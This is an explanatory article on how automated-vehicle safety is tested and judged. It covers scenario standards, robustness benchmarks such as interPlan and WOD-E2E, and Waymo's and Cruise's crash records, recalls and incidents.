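required braking = (speed difference)² / (2 × (gap − speed difference × reaction time))

In one cut-in scenario, an automated vehicle can avoid a collision by braking gently, at 1.5 m/s², if the gap is 40 metres. The required braking rises to 4 m/s² at 20 metres and 20 m/s² at 10 metres, and the last figure is about twice what tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a vehicle to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so engineers must decide which cut-ins a vehicle could be expected to handle.

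They can test points on a grid, but ten values for each of four parameters already give 10,000 tests, and every further parameter multiplies the number by ten. Alternatively, they can draw values at random with the frequencies found in real traffic. Most of these tests will be easy, because most drivers leave enough room. To study the hard cases without distorting the overall result, engineers can draw dangerous values more often and give each test a weight:

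weight = probability of these values in traffic / probability of drawing them in the test

For example, if 0.1% of real cut-ins are dangerous but half of the tested ones are, each dangerous test has a weight of 0.002. If a vehicle crashes in 10% of the dangerous tests and none of the others, its estimated crash rate is 1 in 10,000 real cut-ins.

This estimate depends on the traffic frequencies, and engineers have the least data about extreme values. De Gelder and colleagues add that engineers often assume the parameters are independent, because estimating how they vary together requires much more data. If close cut-ins happen mainly in slow traffic, this assumption would exaggerate how often they happen at high speed.

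### What coverage means

ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) describes a procedure for choosing test scenarios for motorways and other limited-access highways. Developers define the relevant range of scenarios and look for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. They then choose tests that cover the range.

Coverage is the extent to which the tests represent this range, but engineers have no single way to calculate it. Distance driven can't be expressed as a percentage because it has no maximum. Engineers can instead describe the operational design domain (ODD) with tags, such as "rain" or "tunnel", and count the scenarios that contain each tag. They can also check each parameter separately. If they divide each of the four cut-in parameters into ten bands, ten well-chosen tests can include every band and reach 100% coverage, even though those tests include only ten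 of the 10,000 possible combinations. Some engineers measure coverage of the vehicle's software, for example by calculating the share of a neural network's units that the tests activate.

A high percentage means that the tests covered most of a list, but the list may be incomplete. The scenario analysis in ISO 34502 also covers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, and leaves weaknesses in a particular machine-learning model to a separate analysis. This matters for learned policies because they may fail in scenes that no engineer would consider difficult.

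### SOTIF and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because the vehicle misinterprets a scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests show that the vehicle misses pedestrians when the sun is low | Tests show that it handles a cut-in with a gap of 40 metres |
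| Unknown | It would brake too late for an overturned lorry, but nobody has tested this | It would stop for a carnival float, but nobody has tested this |

Developers reduce known hazards by improving the vehicle or restricting its ODD. They have to find unknown hazards first, through road driving, simulation and random tests. ISO 34502 suggests starting with known hazardous scenarios and varying their properties. This is a good way to find related hazards, but varying a scenario in which a car cuts in front of the vehicle is unlikely to produce one with an overturned lorry.

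Developers can't count the scenarios they haven't found, but they can estimate how often new ones will appear. A standard statistical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total encounters

If a fleet has recorded 50,000 unusual encounters, and 100 types appear exactly once among them, the chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new type is about 0.2%. With 1,000 unusual encounters a day, the fleet should meet about two new types daily. The estimate doesn't distinguish dangerous types from harmless ones. It also depends on how engineers define a type, and it stops being valid if the fleet moves to a different kind of city.

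UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to bring such evidence together in a safety case. It lists hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard also requires an independent assessment, but it sets no minimum mileage or pass mark. The developer must also choose indicators to monitor after launch, so that the original list of hazards can be corrected. For example, if the safety case assumes that the vehicle rarely encounters an object it can't classify, the developer should measure how often this happens and revise the case if the assumption is wrong.

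### Euro NCAP's robustness assessment

Euro NCAP, which publishes Europe's safety star ratings for new cars, added robustness to its crash-avoidance tests in January 2026. These tests cover driver-assistance functions, such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, but not self-driving.

In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues explain the change. Manufacturers could tune a car to a few precise test conditions and earn a high score, even if the car did much worse under slightly different, realistic conditions.

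Euro NCAP responded partly by widening the tests. The old version of the test in which the car in front brakes had four cases, all with the same combination of speeds and the same point of impact. The new version has eleven speed combinations and seven points of impact, divided between a Standard Range and a more difficult Extended Range.

Euro NCAP also added "robustness layers", which change details of a test. The decision and control layers slightly change the other road user's speed, acceleration, starting position or direction, or replace the steering robot with normal driving. The perception layers include different clothing, roadside clutter, darkness, glare, rain and fog.

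In the frontal-collision and lane-departure tests, about 80% of the points come from the Standard Range, 10% from the Extended Range and 10% from the robustness layers. Manufacturers first predict how their car will perform. For each scenario, Euro NCAP then picks one decision and control layer at random and repeats some Standard Range tests with it. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails that layer. A car can earn robustness points in a scenario only if it gets at least half of that scenario's Standard Range points.

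For most perception layers, Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's own data. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the assessment is therefore not fully independent. Some loss of performance in rain or fog is acceptable, as long as the function stays available.

Early research on four cars supports using these tests. Some of the cars did well in the standard tests but much worse when the researchers added traffic cones, parked another car nearby or partly hid the pedestrian. Changing the target's speed, direction or starting position generally caused more trouble than changing what the car could see. The research was exploratory, so it doesn't show how common these weaknesses are among new cars.

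The incentive to fix them is still small, because a car could fail every robustness layer and earn up to 90% of the points in these parts of the assessment. Manufacturers also know all the layers in advance, so the assessment measures robustness to known perturbations rather than adaptability.

### Rain, fog and noise in sensor data

Researchers can test perception more systematically by altering recorded sensor data. They take a recording in which people have already labelled the cars and pedestrians, add simulated rain, fog or noise, and measure how much worse a model becomes at finding the labelled objects:

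relative loss = (accuracy on clean data − accuracy on altered data) / accuracy on clean data

A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 45% has lost a quarter of its performance.

In a 2023 study, Dong and colleagues applied 27 kinds of corruption to three driving datasets and tested 24 object-detection models on them. Motion-related corruptions reduced performance the most. Models that combined cameras with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses, were more robust than those that used only cameras, because noise in a camera image doesn't affect the lidar data. Newer models may do better than those tested.

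Tests with perturbations such as simulated fog don't change the correct response, because the car still has to avoid a pedestrian in fog. At the site of an accident, the sensors may work perfectly, but the car has to work out that the vehicles ahead won't move and that it may need to use the oncoming lane. A good score in simulated fog provides little evidence that it can do this.

### CARNOVEL

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to test unfamiliar situations in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*. They trained driving models in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested them on roundabouts, hills and unusually angled turns, none of which had appeared in training. Their benchmark, CARNOVEL, measures three abilities separately:

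- **Detection:** whether the model's uncertainty rises before it crashes or breaks a traffic rule.
- **Recovery:** how often it gets through new scenes in which models that ignore uncertainty fail.
- **Adaptation:** how much its success rate improves as an expert demonstrates what to do.

Their own method trains several models on the same data. Each model rates possible paths by how likely an expert would be to drive them. If the models' ratings of a path differ widely, the scene is probably unfamiliar. The car can then choose the path with the best average rating or the path whose lowest rating is highest.

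| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Several models, best average rating | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Several models, best lowest rating | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Choosing the path whose lowest rating is highest is a worst-case design, but it protects against errors in the models rather than against a list of road conditions. It more than doubled success on roundabouts, so in this experiment a robust way of choosing paths also improved zero-shot adaptability. However, each method had only 50 roundabout trials, and the car still failed in most of them.

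Two existing methods scored almost perfectly on the standard CARLA Challenge, where models could train on the same kinds of scenario as the test, but they succeeded in only 8% and 20% of the roundabout trials.

Disagreement between the models also helped predict crashes four seconds ahead. In the adaptive version, the car signalled an expert to take over when disagreement was high, then learned from what the expert did. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations, though Filos and colleagues warn that the method can make the car lose earlier skills. The later rare-event benchmarks interPlan and WOD-E2E cover a wider range of events but don't score detection or adaptation separately.

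### interPlan and the missing lane change

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduced interPlan, a set of 80 simulated scenarios. The researchers added accident sites, construction zones, parked vehicles and pedestrians who step into the road to real traffic recordings from the nuPlan dataset. In other scenarios, they changed the destination so that the car had to change lanes. The simulator supplies every object's position, so the benchmark tests the car's decisions but not its perception.

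None of the planners had trained on the altered scenarios. A planner scores 0 in a scenario if it causes a collision or gets stuck behind an obstacle.

| Planner | Type | Common scenarios | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 |

The rule-based planners did better overall, but the scores can be misleading. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, yet it scored 62 in the lane-change scenarios by driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. It scored 0 at accident sites, as did every other existing planner except DTPP, which scored 18.

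Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) found in *RAD-LAD* that much of the difficulty came from manoeuvres the planners lacked. They extended PDM-Closed to update its route at every step, use neighbouring lanes and relax some traffic rules when its path was blocked. The extended planner had the best interPlan result among rule-based planners. They also built a planner from a language model, which had the best result among learned planners, and then combined the two planners.

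The extended rule-based planner is clearly more capable than PDM-Closed, but its result is weaker evidence of adaptability than it seems, because engineers knew about the blocked lanes and added the manoeuvres needed to get past them. The blocked lanes had become known perturbations, which can happen with the scenarios in any published benchmark.

The language model also had to be fast. It produces about 20 plans a second, or about ten if it first writes a short explanation. Earlier language-based planners produced two or three. A car moving at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres between plans at ten plans a second, and 5 to 7.5 metres at two or three.

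*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) presents a newer test, InterPlan-LongTail, which adds eight types of scenario, including one where the car must yield to two pedestrians, one after the other. These events are less familiar to planners designed around interPlan. However, the test uses the same simulator and scoring system, so it can't show whether a planner depends on quirks of either.

### WOD-E2E and its human-rated score

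For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched records of real driving from Waymo, which operates robotaxis, for rare events such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles blocking a lane. From a sample of about 6.4 million miles, automatic filters selected 6,888 miles, and people kept about 30% of those. The miles they kept made up about 0.03% of the sample. The published dataset contains 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long.

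Benchmarks often measure how far a model's planned path is from the path the recorded car took. This can penalise a good decision when a driver could either stop for an obstacle or go around it. For WOD-E2E, human raters instead scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, based on safety, legality, reaction time, unnecessary braking and efficiency.

A model gets the rater's score if its own path stays close enough to a rated one. Further away, the score falls:

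score = rater's score × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. At 11 m/s or more, the permitted distance after three seconds is 1 metre to the side and 4 metres along the road. A model that is 1.2 metres to the side of a path with a perfect rating therefore scores 6.3. The benchmark uses the best match among the three paths, averages the scores at three and five seconds, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

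Poutine, the best model that Xu and colleagues describe, scored 7.99, while a simple, lightweight model scored 7.54. A model can have a high average score despite serious failures. For example, it could score 8 by matching a perfect path in two-thirds of the scenes and getting the minimum score in the rest, and an overcautious stop and a crash can both get the minimum. A safety assessment would also need the share of scenes in which the model chose a dangerous path.

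The dataset includes 2,037 training segments from the same categories as the test. A model trained on them is tested on new examples of known kinds of event, so its score measures robustness more than adaptability. In one experiment, this training raised a model's score only from 7.14 to 7.22. The test also doesn't carry out the planned path, so it can't show whether the car would recover from a small mistake or make it worse.

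### Models that reason in words

Some newer driving models describe the scene and decide what to do in words before planning a path. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested them on KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 unusual scenes from real roads. None of the driving models had trained on the dataset. A path like an expert's scores up to 10, a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction scores up to 4, and a crash scores 0.

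| Model | Normal score | Without reasoning | Carrying out the stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (no reasoning) | 3.29 | | |
| DMAD (no reasoning) | 3.52 | | |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. This is true of the best ones, but their reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. Removing the reasoning barely changed the four scores and slightly improved three of them. The advantage may come from the models' training data or size.

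The models' plans often did not match their stated actions. In one example, a model's text described slowing down and steering left around a closed part of the lane, but its plan was to continue straight ahead at the same speed. Alpamayo 2's plans included all of its stated actions in only 14% of scenes, compared with 50% for the most consistent of the ten models tested.

The last column gives the results when simple software turned each model's stated actions into a path. Results improved for eight of the ten models, so their written decisions were often better than their planned movements. Results got worse for the two Alpamayo models. A developer therefore can't assume that a car will act as sensibly or as badly as its explanation suggests.

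These results also come from planned paths that no car followed. In one comparison, scores for such paths had a correlation of 0.59 with scores from full simulation, so one accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

### What a simulator can and can't produce

Full simulation lets the car act and other road users respond. The main objection is that a simulator can only produce events that its makers programmed or that it can generate from its training data. A simulator may also produce false failures. When Hallgarten and colleagues searched ordinary nuPlan simulations for hard cases, they found 51 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28 of them, the cause was a fault in the simulation, such as a car whose starting position was off the road or another vehicle that ran a red light.

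The choice of simulated drivers can change which type of planner looks better. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-based traffic with simulated drivers learned from data. Rule-based planners then scored lower, and learned planners scored higher. The rule-based planners' lead in the original tests may therefore have come partly from driving among cars that followed similar rules.

Simulations generated by world models weaken part of the objection. A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will look as the car moves through it. Waymo has built one on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a much broader range of video than a robotaxi fleet records. Waymo's model can generate scenes that the company's cars may never have encountered, such as an elephant in the road. But an elephant that looks realistic may not move realistically, and someone still has to think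 of requesting the scene.

A simulator can be useful without producing every possible event. If a car fails in a plausible simulated scene, engineers can recreate the important parts on a test track and fix the problem. Passing is weaker evidence, because the car may still fail in a scene that the simulator can't produce. Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at estimating how often a car will fail, because the failure rate also depends on how often events that nobody thought to simulate happen on real roads.

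## Records and incidents from driverless fleets

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's count, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Also in 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, and California barred them from its freeways. Both records are accurate as far as anyone has shown. They are compatible because a car can enter a closed lane without causing a crash that injures someone.

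### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo does the analysis itself, using methods that its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. It gets data on its own crashes from the reports that driverless-car operators must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For the human benchmark, it uses police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the counties where it operates.

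The researchers then raise the human benchmark's injury crash rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
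|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The correction for unreported crashes affects the size of the reduction in injury crashes, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. The airbag comparison, which has no such correction, shows a reduction of 82%.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody has good data on how far such drivers travel. A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly accounts for the old cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

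The improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### What outsiders have checked

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written account of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This step was needed because Waymo must report even trivial scrapes, which human drivers often don't report. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

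That is a reduction of 68%, smaller than Waymo's 82%, but the two figures cover different crashes and different years. The institute's study used about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. In many of the remaining rear-end crashes, another vehicle therefore probably hit the robotaxi, though a robotaxi can contribute to such a crash by braking unexpectedly.

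*Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (Benzinga, 2026) reported that Austin was the only one of four cities where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate. This may reflect how few driverless miles Waymo had there before 2025. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data on autonomous vehicles is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Teoh and colleagues largely agree, and say that reading every crash account by hand won't be sustainable as fleets grow. Their study also relied on Waymo for some of its mileage figures.

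A more serious limit is that the comparison omits some roads and some kinds of harm. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to compare. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Crash reports also miss harm that involves no collision. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such incidents rarely appear in the federal data, according to The Verge (2026).

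### What an average hides about rare situations

A robotaxi could be dangerous in a rare situation and still have an excellent average safety record. Suppose a situation, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, arises once per million miles. If a robotaxi injured someone in one of every ten such encounters, that would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77, and its advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82% to 80%.

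A perfect record in a rare situation is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of failure in each encounter is p, the chance of getting through n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table applies this to 271 million miles, assuming no failures.

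| How often the situation arises | Encounters | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 100,000 miles | About 2,700 | 0.1% |
| Once per million miles | About 270 | 1.1% |
| Once per 10 million miles | About 27 | 10.5% |
| Once per 100 million miles | About 3 | 63% |

Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that the encounters are independent and the software stayed the same. If Waymo replaced the relevant software halfway through, only the second half of the encounters involved the current version, and the bound for a once-per-million-miles situation doubles to 2.2%.

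The same problem applies to deaths. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average about 2.7 over Waymo's distance. An equally safe fleet would still have no fatal crashes about 7% of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes.

Outsiders can't estimate how often the cars fail at work zones or hand signals without knowing how many they handled successfully. Waymo publishes its miles and crashes, but the comparison doesn't include those counts.

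### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to identify closures.

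On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones separating open lanes from closed ones. A passenger told reporters that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible causes, which could occur together. The software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might avoid a merging lorry by moving through a gap in the cones into the construction zone, which is also a known hazard.

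Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The recall was a software update that made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more priority and slowed the cars when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned roadworks in advance, and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

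Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the new recall documents that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic while workers cleared crash debris.

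California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its other markets the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt of the year.

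Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. It kept the cars off freeways as an interim remedy and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month. Waymo has to show the California DMV that it has corrected the problems before the cars can return to freeways there. It continues to test on freeways elsewhere with trained staff behind the wheel.

Waymo's filings describe 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The June remedy was therefore not enough, though it may have reduced the rate per mile if Waymo drove many more freeway miles in the autumn.

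The counts also overstate the number of separate mistakes. Seven cars with the same software entered closed lanes on the same day, which is closer to one repeated error than to seven independent ones. None of the 24 incidents involved a collision or an injury, so they would not have raised Waymo's crash rate even if its comparison had included freeways.

### Asking for help during the San Francisco power cut

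On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic.

Waymo explained in a blog post three days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

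Asking for confirmation works well when one signal is broken. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 10 requests arrive each minute, no car waits long. If a power cut raises that to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

Testing a single car at a single dark signal would not have revealed this weakness. Counting successful crossings would also have missed it, because the total of 7,000 is high. All of them took place during one power cut, so they are only one test of how the whole service copes with such an event.

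Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This should reduce requests, though it also means a person will check fewer of the cars' decisions.

### Pulling over after a collision

A crash involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had much worse consequences. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

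Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. The software had also failed to keep track of the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

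Pulling over is usually a better minimal risk condition than stopping in the lane, as in the Stanford commentary's deer example. But when a person is under the car, it is safest for the car to stay stopped in the lane. A rule that always ranks the shoulder above the lane would wrongly require it to pull over.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how they respond after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove as far as Waymo's has would have about 3 to 27 such crashes. Cruise had driven only about 5 million driverless miles, too few to show that its vehicles were safe in this situation.

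The case also shows that companies' own reports can be unreliable. Cruise's first crash report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and the company later admitted to submitting a false report. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

### Whether the situations were new

Most of these rare situations belonged to familiar categories, so failures in them may not show a lack of adaptability. The table lists three other problems that led Waymo to recall its software.

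| Situation | What was familiar | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway work zones | Cones, signs and closed lanes | The car missed the zone or gave priority to other hazards |
| School buses | Flashing lights and a stop arm | The car stopped, then moved off too early |
| Flooded roads | Water that the car had detected | On faster roads, the car slowed but might not stop |
| Police directing traffic | Hand signals | Something briefly hid the officer from the car |
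| Power cut | Dark traffic signals | Too many cars asked for help at once |
| Cruise collision | A collision with a pedestrian | The car misjudged the impact and moved with her underneath |

The flooded roads are the clearest example of weak robustness because the cars didn't need to recognise anything new. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that had already detected a lane they might be unable to cross but still responded wrongly.

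Waymo's cars have also committed traffic violations around school buses. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and updated every affected car. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo deployed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The later violations were failures in a known situation, since Waymo had already tried to correct the fault.

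The incident with the hidden police officer is harder to classify. The car followed the officer's directions correctly until something blocked its view, and a collision followed. Engineers know about hand signals and blocked views, but they may never have tested the two together. The power cut presented a familiar problem, dark traffic signals, in unfamiliar numbers.

Cruise's crash is the strongest candidate for a novel situation, since few developers would have listed in advance a pedestrian being thrown into the car's path by another driver and then trapped under the car. Even so, Cruise had designed a response to collisions, and it failed because the software misjudged the type of collision.

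Only the companies know exactly what was on their lists. "Work zone" is also a broad category, and a vehicle tested on 50 layouts may still meet one that differs in some important way, so a failure in a work zone is not necessarily a failure of robustness. But each of these companies had some response ready for the general kind of event, so the failures can't be attributed to surprises that nobody could have foreseen.

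### How the company adapts on behalf of its cars

A robotaxi company can adapt its service for novel situations that its cars cannot handle alone, for example through remote assistance. When a Waymo car cannot reliably interpret its surroundings, it can request more information from a person. The car continues to drive itself, unlike a household robot whose remote operator controls its arms. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance programme in line with industry best practice.

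The crash record therefore measures the cars and the staff together. This is the right measure for a passenger, who cares whether the trip is safe rather than who made each decision. It is less useful for judging how well the software adapts, because Waymo's comparison doesn't separate out the miles on which a person helped.

Geofencing, which means restricting cars to a mapped area, lets a company keep its cars out of situations they can't yet handle. Waymo did this when it took its cars off freeways. It also recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might let them drive onto flooded roads, and as an interim remedy it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

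These restrictions work immediately, but they have drawbacks for passengers. Inquisitr notes that before Waymo could use freeways on the San Francisco Peninsula, some trips there took 45 minutes or more than an hour, and that longer routes now mean higher fares. Local streets also expose the cars to more junctions and pedestrians, which could offset some of the safety benefit.

Fleet-wide updates let every car benefit from one car's mistake. Human drivers can't learn from each other's near misses this way. Waymo updated all 3,871 vehicles in the June recall within two weeks, but 79 days passed between the first work-zone entry in Phoenix and the end of the update, and the fleet had 12 more entries in that time.

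Updates also seem to have the same weakness as training a robot on a list of perturbations. After the April incidents, Waymo worked on its cars' awareness of freeway closures, but in May the cars drove between cones from a neighbouring lane. After the June update, they still entered closed lanes, and one tried to pass a police traffic break. Waymo hasn't published enough about the autumn incidents to show whether they had the same causes as the earlier ones. If they did, the update was inadequate, but if not, Waymo may have been correcting particular versions of the problem while leaving similar ones in place.

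### Restricted services and general drivers

Developers disagree about whether to start with a small set of conditions or build a car that can drive anywhere. Waymo takes the first approach. It produces a safety case, opens its service in chosen cities and checks the safety case against the crash record before expanding. Supporters can also argue that a restricted service starts preventing crashes sooner. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

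Tesla and the British company Wayve argue for general drivers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that a car that needs a geofence isn't truly self-driving, and that a system that depends on detailed maps becomes brittle when the road changes. Tesla also says that the millions of cars it has sold give it far more examples of rare events than a robotaxi fleet could collect. Wayve argues that a driver trained on broad data can carry its skills to new cities and car models, so a company doesn't have to map and engineer each place separately.

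Roadworks provide some support for each side. A company that knows about a planned closure can mark it on the map and route its cars around it. A closure that police set up five minutes ago won't be on the map, so the car has to interpret cones, flashing lights and slow patrol vehicles on the spot. General training should help with this, but the freeway record can't show how much, because it contains no comparison between a general driver and a restricted one on the same roads.

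A general driver is much harder to prove safe than a restricted service, because every new climate, type of road and set of local customs adds situations that each need their own evidence. A restricted service can also withdraw from a situation that goes badly. Waymo was still providing more than half a million trips a week on city streets after it left the freeways. A carmaker that sells a car as able to drive anywhere could also disable self-driving on freeways, but that would take away something its customers had paid for.

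A company can combine the two approaches, because one concerns how it trains the driver and the other where it lets the driver operate. Tesla itself opened its robotaxi service in June 2025 in a limited part of Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat. Starting with a general driver in a restricted area seems more sensible, provided the company expands the area only as evidence accumulates. The driver would still need to respond well to surprises, since the San Francisco power cut happened on streets that Waymo had already mapped and driven many times.
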